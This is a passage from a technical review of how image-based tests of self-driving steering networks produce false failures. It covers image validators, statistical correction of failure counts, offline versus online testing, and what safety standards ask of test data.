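
Dola and colleagues go further than filtering. They add the VAE's score to the search objective, so that the generator searches for images that are both familiar and useful as tests. This avoids making images only to discard them, but the tester never sees the unfamiliar cases. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (2020) argues instead that software can't filter out unrealistic cases automatically, because nobody can specify the distribution of real images. In that study, people decided whether each image matched its label, which takes less effort than choosing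 a label.

A better reply to the objection is to compare each image with its original instead of with the training data. HiL-TV mostly does this, and the road check does it entirely. A snowy picture can then pass as long as the equipment or the road is intact. HiL-TV's results on rain, fog and snow are encouraging, but the paper doesn't report light and heavy weather separately, so HiL-TV's mistakes could be concentrated in the heaviest snow.

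Comparison doesn't fully remove the objection. The HiL-TV paper gives a white-out as an example of an invalid image, since even experts couldn't find a defect in it. That is a sound reason to exclude it from a test of defect detection. But a real camera in Canada will record white-outs, and the company would want to know if its network confidently reported healthy equipment in one.

Testers can also limit the loss of genuine failures by keeping the rejected ones and inspecting a sample. In the worked example, the filter removes 972 failures, 72 of them genuine, so a random sample of 100 would contain about seven genuine failures. Seven pictures of the same snowy road would be a clear sign that the filter is rejecting valid images.

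### Human labels and vision-language models

Some newer validators learn from people's judgements about validity. *DeepNaqqal* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) retrained existing object-recognition networks on the human verdicts from Riccio and Tonella's audit. All the training images were reported failures, so the validator learns from the kind of image on which its errors matter most. Any extra examples are slightly altered copies of existing ones, kept only if the classifier still gets them wrong.

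DeepNaqqal agreed with people more often than six other validators did on all three image-recognition tasks tested, and it was up to 14 percent more accurate than the best of them. It also worked on images from generators that it hadn't seen in training. However, it only checks whether an image is recognisable, so it doesn't solve the problem of changed labels.

The alternatives included multimodal language models, which process both text and images. A tester gives the model a written definition of validity and an image, and a program converts its reply into "valid" or "invalid". This method requires no training data, and the model can reject a patchwork of familiar textures that a VAE would accept. But the model can describe things that aren't in the image, and its answer may vary between runs.

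Researchers already use these models to judge driving scenes. In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026), two small open models judge generated road images. Each describes the scene, lists up to three clues about its realism, and answers yes or no to whether a driver could plausibly encounter it. That question covers images that couldn't occur, but not images in which the correct answer has changed. The evaluator in *Are AI-Generated Driving Videos Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) relies less on a single verdict. It asks a model many narrow questions about a video and uses the confidence in each possible answer as a measurement, much as HiL-TV uses its 13 measures.

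Agreement between such verdicts and human ones varies by model and task. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports agreement of only about 70 percent on three driving-related tasks. A validator that correctly classified 70 percent of valid images and 70 percent of invalid ones would raise precision in the worked example to 48 percent, but it would also discard 120 genuine failures. Stronger models may do better. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), the best commercial models judged flaws in AI-generated images about as well as people did.

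*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open vision-language models on driving decisions and found that they responded too little to changes in the weather or the scene. They also tended to favour "yes" or "no" regardless of the picture, and gave confident answers when there was no picture. The study didn't test them as validators, but a validator has to notice such changes. To check whether a validator's verdict depends on the road, testers could borrow the study's method and ask for the verdict again with the image removed or the road deliberately bent.

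## What a failure count can support in a safety claim

Even a filtered count contains an unknown number of false failures, and how much they matter depends on what someone wants to conclude. A single confirmed failure disproves the claim that a network always steers correctly in fog, even if most of the other reports are false. But people usually draw broader conclusions from a count, such as that a system fails often, that one model is safer than another, that retraining helped, or that the testing was thorough. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real driving and concludes that finding failures, comparing versions, deciding pass or fail, and estimating risk on the road each need different evidence.

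### Correcting a count with a sample

Suppose a tool reports 1,000 failures, and inspectors examine 100 of them at random and judge 40 false. The estimated precision is 60 percent, so about 600 of the 1,000 are genuine. Another random 100 would have given a slightly different answer. The usual allowance for this is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the precision in the sample and n the number inspected. Here it gives 60 percent plus or minus 9.6 points. A slightly more accurate formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 50 to 69 percent, so roughly 500 to 690 of the reports are genuine. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many inspections.

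The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the inspectors' mistakes. If they misjudge 20 percent of genuine reports and 20 percent of false ones, then 40 "false" verdicts in 100 suggest that about 33 percent of the reports are actually false, because 0.8 × 33 + 0.2 × 67 is about 40. About 670 of the reports would then be genuine. Testers can estimate the inspectors' error rate by mixing in some cases they already know to be genuine or false.

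Testers also need a separate sample for each network and each transformation. When Tian and colleagues checked DeepTest's failures, they judged 11 of Rambo's 27 failures in rain to be false, but only 28 of its 4,112 in fog. A random sample of 100 from all of Rambo's failures would contain about 85 from fog and, on average, less than one from rain, so it would give a good estimate for the total but almost no information about rain. Testers also can't reuse one network's precision for another on the same pictures, because a badly made picture may cause an error in one network but not the other.

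With separate samples, the corrected total is the sum over the groups:

genuine failures = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …,

where N is the number of reports in a group and p its precision. Suppose 800 reports come from fog and 200 from shifted images, and inspectors find 80 of 100 genuine in the first group and 20 of 100 in the second. The total is 640 + 40 = 680, give or take about 65. A developer also learns that the fog failures deserve attention and that most of the others don't.

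These figures describe only the reports the tool produced. If 1,000 reports come from ten stretches of road, precision on a new recording could be very different, even if inspectors examine every old report.

### Claims that a system fails often

A claim about how often a network fails requires a failure rate, so testers have to remove invalid images from the number of tests as well as from the number of failures. Suppose the 1,000 reports came from 10,000 images, 2,000 of which were invalid, and all 400 false reports came from invalid images. Removing the invalid images leaves 600 failures in 8,000 tests, which lowers the failure rate from 10 to 7.5 percent. Removing only the false reports would give 6 percent, which is too low because the 10,000 tests still include the invalid images. The network passed on 1,600 of those images, so testers have to inspect a sample of the passes as well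 as the failures. They could then also find passes that are false because the correct steering angle had changed.

Even the corrected rate describes the test set, not the road. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, scenarios chosen to expose failures don't directly show how often those failures would happen in use. Suppose half the test images show fog, and the network fails on 20 percent of the foggy images and 1 percent of the clear ones. It fails on 10.5 percent of the tests. If a car meets such fog 1 percent of the time, the rate on the road is

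0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.2%.

Neither DeepTest nor DeepRoad was designed to estimate such a rate. Their totals show that the networks changed their answers on many altered images, and inspecting those images can show that some of the new answers were wrong.

### Claims that one model is safer than another

False failures can reverse a ranking of models by failure count. Suppose model A has 1,000 reported failures with a precision of 60 percent, and model B has 700 with a precision of 90 percent. A then has about 600 genuine failures and B about 630. If each precision was estimated from a sample of 100 reported failures, the intervals for the number of genuine failures are roughly 500 to 690 for A and 580 to 660 for B. These overlap so much that the evidence doesn't favour either model.

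Using the same images for both models helps, though it doesn't make the false failures cancel out. It does reduce the inspection work. If both models fail on the same 500 images, those images add equally to both counts, and any that turn out to be invalid come off both counts equally. The difference depends on the 500 images on which only A failed and the 200 on which only B failed, so inspectors can concentrate on those. (This works for invalid images and wrong expected answers. A tolerance problem can affect one model's output and not the other's.)

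The models must also have the same tolerance, and in DeepTest they didn't. Even then, a lower count of genuine prediction errors doesn't guarantee better driving. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) cites a 2018 study by Codevilla and colleagues in which two networks with similar prediction errors differed substantially in how well they drove.

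### Claims that retraining made a model safer

Many developers add the failures they find to the training data. Tian and colleagues tried this with the Epoch network. They added synthetic fog and rain to images from one recording and retrained the network on its original data plus a random 66 percent of the altered images. They then tested it on the remaining 34 percent and on the unaltered versions of those images.

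| Epoch's error | Unaltered images | Foggy images | Rainy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The paper labels these figures mean squared errors, but they are probably root mean squared errors. Tian and colleagues conclude that retraining can improve accuracy by up to 46 percent, the improvement in rain.

The test images came from the same drive as the retraining images and had the same artificial fog and rain. The frames were a twentieth of a second apart and were split at random, so about 88 percent of the test frames had at least one immediate neighbour in the retraining set (1 − 0.34²). The network could do well on them by reusing what it had just learned about that stretch of road.

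The table suggests that this happened, because after retraining the error is lower on the rainy images than on the unaltered ones. Drawing rain over a picture doesn't make the road easier to follow, so the network had probably become familiar with these rainy pictures. The experiment shows that retraining reduced Epoch's errors on one kind of artificial weather on one road. To show that the network had become better at driving in rain, Tian and colleagues would have had to test it in real rain on a road it hadn't seen.

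False failures make a drop in the failure count a less reliable sign of safer driving. A network can learn to ignore black bands in the test images, for example, which lowers its failure count without changing its behaviour on real roads. If the count falls from 1,000 to 650 while the number of genuine failures falls from 600 to 590, total failures have dropped by 35 percent but genuine failures by less than 2 percent.

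Retraining on wrong expected answers can do harm. If a developer retrains a network on sideways-shifted images that keep the old steering angle, the network learns not to steer back when the car has turned off course. Its failure count on shifted images will fall because it has learned the wrong behaviour. The fog and rain images did not have this problem, since neither fog nor rain normally changes the correct angle much.

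### Claims that testing was thorough

A large number of failures can suggest a thorough search, since a test set that finds none may be too easy. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, base a procedure on this idea. Testers add new data to a test set, measure the network's performance again, and treat a drop as a sign that the new data have uncovered a defect. Sahu and Carlan tried the procedure on a network that recognises stop signs and another that finds railway tracks, and performance fell on both enlarged test sets.

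But an image in which nobody could recognise the stop sign would also lower the measured performance, so the procedure rewards invalid images unless someone checks validity. Invalid images can likewise raise neuron coverage as much as valid ones do.

A more useful measure of thoroughness starts from a list of the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive. Testing every combination of conditions is impossible. Ul Haq and colleagues described their simulated scenes with 32 attributes, such as road type, weather and speed, which gave more than four billion combinations. They instead used 90 scenarios that together include every possible pair of attribute values. Snow, for instance, appears at least once with every permitted type of road.

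Invalid tests can make such a list look complete when it isn't. If the only image of fog on a bend shows fog that no camera would record, the tester has marked the condition as covered without testing it. The list can also lead testers to combinations that hardly ever occur. Sahu and Carlan give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow, and advise testers to consider how likely a combination is and how hard it would be to record. A claim of thoroughness should therefore include the number of valid tests for each condition. The number of failures is no substitute, because 4,000 foggy frames from one drive may cover a single condition.

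### When a wrong prediction becomes a driving failure

Even a genuine prediction error may have no effect on where the car goes. *DeepManeuver* (von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum, 2023) explains that one wrong output is unlikely to push a car off course for long. The system limits how fast the steering can change, and the network processes dozens of images a second, so later predictions soon replace the bad one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a 10-degree steering error that lasts one frame turns a car with 2.8 metres between its axles by at most about 1.5 degrees. If the same error lasts a second, the car turns by 30 degrees.

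Small errors can add up across frames to a failure that isn't visible in any single frame. Two groups have measured how often offline and online tests agree.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested the steering networks Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda on the same 90 simulated scenarios. In the offline test, the networks predicted steering angles for recorded images, and the simulator calculated the correct angles from the path of the road. A scenario counted as a failure if the average error reached 2.5 degrees. In the online test, the networks steered, and a scenario counted as a failure if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre.

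Stocco and colleagues suspected that this design made offline testing look worse than it is. Once the network starts to steer the car off the road, the camera shows views that the recorded drive never included, so the recorded steering angles are no longer correct for those views. An average over the whole scenario also mixes a few seconds of bad steering with a long stretch of good steering.

They therefore repeated an earlier version of the comparison with a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and with a simulated copy of both. They trained new versions of Autumn and Chauffeur for each setting. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera images in 18 ways, including noise, blur and artificial weather, and the car left the track in all 72 runs. They examined only the three seconds before the car left the track in each run. They matched every frame to the most similar image in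 the training set and used the human driver's steering angle for that image as the correct answer. For comparison, they used 18 scenarios of normal driving for each network in each setting.

In the table, a false alarm is an offline failure in a scenario that the network drove safely.

| Study | Network | Driving failures | Missed offline | Offline failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
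| Ul Haq and colleagues | Autumn | 76 | 40 | 37 | 1 |
| | Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| | Komanda | 76 | 53 | 24 | 1 |
| Stocco and colleagues, simulated car | Autumn | 18 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| | Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Stocco and colleagues, physical car | Autumn | 18 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| | Chauffeur | 18 | 0 | 23 | 5 |

In the first study, the offline tests missed 150 of 224 driving failures, or 67 percent. In the second they missed 4 of 72. (The last row follows the text and column totals of the paper, since one line of its table contains a misprint.)

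The choice of which seconds to average explains much of the difference. When Stocco and colleagues averaged errors over whole scenarios, as the first study had done, their offline test on the simulated car missed 11 of 18 failures for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur. Large errors therefore usually did occur just before the car left the track, but averaging over the whole scenario hid them.

This doesn't vindicate tools such as DeepTest, however. Stocco and colleagues knew when each car had left the track and looked at the seconds before it, using images that the network's own driving had produced. A tester with a stored recording has neither the failure times nor images from the network's own driving. Their scenarios were also easy to tell apart, since half had corrupted images that always led to failure and the other half had clean ones. The first study is closer to testing a network on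 someone else's recording.

Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which an offline test would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule they found predicted agreement between offline and online tests with 71 percent accuracy. The rule applied only to Chauffeur, on straight roads with pavement beside them.

### False alarms on real images

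The physical car also produced false failures from unaltered camera images. Nine of its 43 offline failures, or 21 percent, came from normal driving in which the car stayed on the track. Stocco and colleagues examined the four from the Autumn network. In one, the human driver had corrected the car's path after taking a bend fast, while the network steered almost straight. In another, the human took a bend with about 10 degrees of steering and the network used the full 16. In a third, the network began to turn a few frames before the human had. The test counted these differences in driving style as errors.

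The tolerance may have contributed. Both studies set it to 0.1 on a steering scale from −1 to +1, which is 2.5 degrees on a car that steers up to 25 degrees but only 1.6 degrees on one that steers up to 16.

In ordinary use, the false share could be far higher than 21 percent, because half the scenarios in this experiment were failures by design. On the physical car, the offline test caught 34 of 36 failures and raised a false alarm in 9 of 36 normal scenarios. If only one scenario in a hundred ended in a driving failure, the same two rates would make about 96 percent of the reports false. That figure is only an illustration, because the normal scenarios came from just two laps, but in any test of a system that usually works, the false share rises as failures become rarer.

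By the same reasoning, the simulation results from Ul Haq and colleagues look better than they should. Only 2 of their 76 offline failures were false alarms, but the networks failed to drive safely in 83 percent of the scenarios, so a tester who picked scenarios at random and called them failures would have been right that often.

### Why false failures are no evidence of safety

Showing that many of a system's reported failures were false rebuts the claim that it failed 1,000 times, but doesn't show that the system is safe. If a network fails on a picture with impossible fog, the tester still doesn't know what it would do in real fog. Discarding that report reduces the number of tests by one without adding a pass.

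The failures that the tool missed also remain. In the study by Ul Haq and colleagues, the offline tests missed twice as many driving failures as they caught.

If a network passes n independent, valid tests without a failure, the tests show with 95 percent confidence only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Passing 3,000 such tests rules out rates above roughly one in 1,000 at that confidence level. Frames from one video aren't independent, so passing on 3,000 of them supports a much weaker claim. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of road testing, which is why developers rely on simulation.

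### What standards require of test data

One standard that applies here is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It deals with hazards that arise because a system's specification was inadequate or because part of the system doesn't perform well enough. A steering network that misreads a wet road is an example of the second. The standard offers a general framework for arguing that no unreasonable risk remains from such shortcomings. It includes sections on evaluating the remaining risk and on recommending whether to release the system, and an annex of guidance on verification and validation. ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025.

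Sahu and Carlan report that current standards such as ISO 21448 require training, testing and validation data to be good approximations of the real world, but give no practical guidance on collecting it. A developer who wants to include transformed images in a safety argument therefore has to justify them. Inspecting a sample of the images and stating the precision would be a reasonable start. Resemblance to the training data would be a poor justification, because a validator that measures it may reject images of real rain.

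ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in safety-related systems of series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a convincing claim that no unreasonable risk remains. The August 2024 draft includes a separate clause with general requirements for data. The document addresses unwanted behaviour of the whole vehicle that results from inadequate AI outputs. A count of wrong steering angles concerns only the outputs, so a developer who cites one also has to use online tests to show how those errors affect the car.

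Other bodies address simulated tests more directly. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle rules, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and call for developers to justify applying the results beyond the scenarios compared. Euro NCAP, which publishes crash-safety ratings, checks simulation models and verifies them with physical tests. Its procedure allows simulations in which the car perceives its surroundings perfectly, so a pass doesn't show that a network can cope with fog.

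### What researchers measure today

The October 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows that published studies rarely trace an unrealistic input to its effect on safety. Of the 235 studies, 107 compared sensor data or the output of perception systems, for instance by measuring how closely a generated image resembles a real one. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Three studies covered all four of the survey's main groups of measurements: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

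Most studies evaluate their methods in some way, and 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. But a closer resemblance may not matter, because better image quality can leave the car's behaviour unchanged. A small timing error can still turn a pass into a failure when the car brakes at the last moment.

In the survey, false alarms are failures in simulation that don't recur in reality, and they waste engineers' time. False confidence arises when a system passes in simulation but fails on the road, so dangerous faults go undetected. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to run the same scenarios in both settings and publish the results for all four combinations of pass and fail. They warn that stricter criteria reduce false confidence but usually produce more false alarms.

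Outsiders can seldom check the published counts by inspecting a sample of the failures, because the researchers in 188 of the 235 studies (80 percent) reported no publicly available code, data or other material.

### Keeping unrealistic pictures as stress tests

Some testers would keep the unrealistic pictures anyway. Engineers in other fields routinely test products under conditions harsher than any they expect, because a part that breaks early under excessive load may have a weakness that would show up much later in ordinary use. Sahu and Carlan likewise want test data that cause problems for a network, and point out that adding noisy images to a test set doesn't reduce its coverage of ordinary conditions, since the original images are still there.

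The experiment with the small car gives this argument some support. When Stocco and colleagues applied artificial corruptions to the live camera images, the physical car left the track. A network that reacts badly to strange images can therefore drive badly when its camera produces them, and cameras develop faults, get dirty and face into the sun.

In the same experiment, every corrupted run ended in failure, for both networks and in both settings. A test that every network fails can't show which of two is safer or whether retraining has helped. A useful stress test needs to apply the corruption at several strengths, so that the tester can record the strength at which each network begins to fail. The human limits that Hu and colleagues measured could serve as a reference.

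A stress test also needs a correct answer. Noise doesn't move the road, so the original steering angle still applies until the noise hides the road. A 100-pixel shift changes the correct angle, and a completely white picture has no correct angle. For a white picture, the tester could check whether the system detects the problem and slows down or hands over to the driver, but that tests the whole system rather than the steering network.

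Stress-test failures belong in a separate count from failures on realistic images, because a combined total no longer describes driving conditions that a car could meet. A tester can move a stress-test failure to the realistic count by finding a realistic condition that causes the same mistake. For example, if a network steers wrongly when an image has a black band along its left edge, the tester can cover the left edge of a real lens with mud and drive the same road again.
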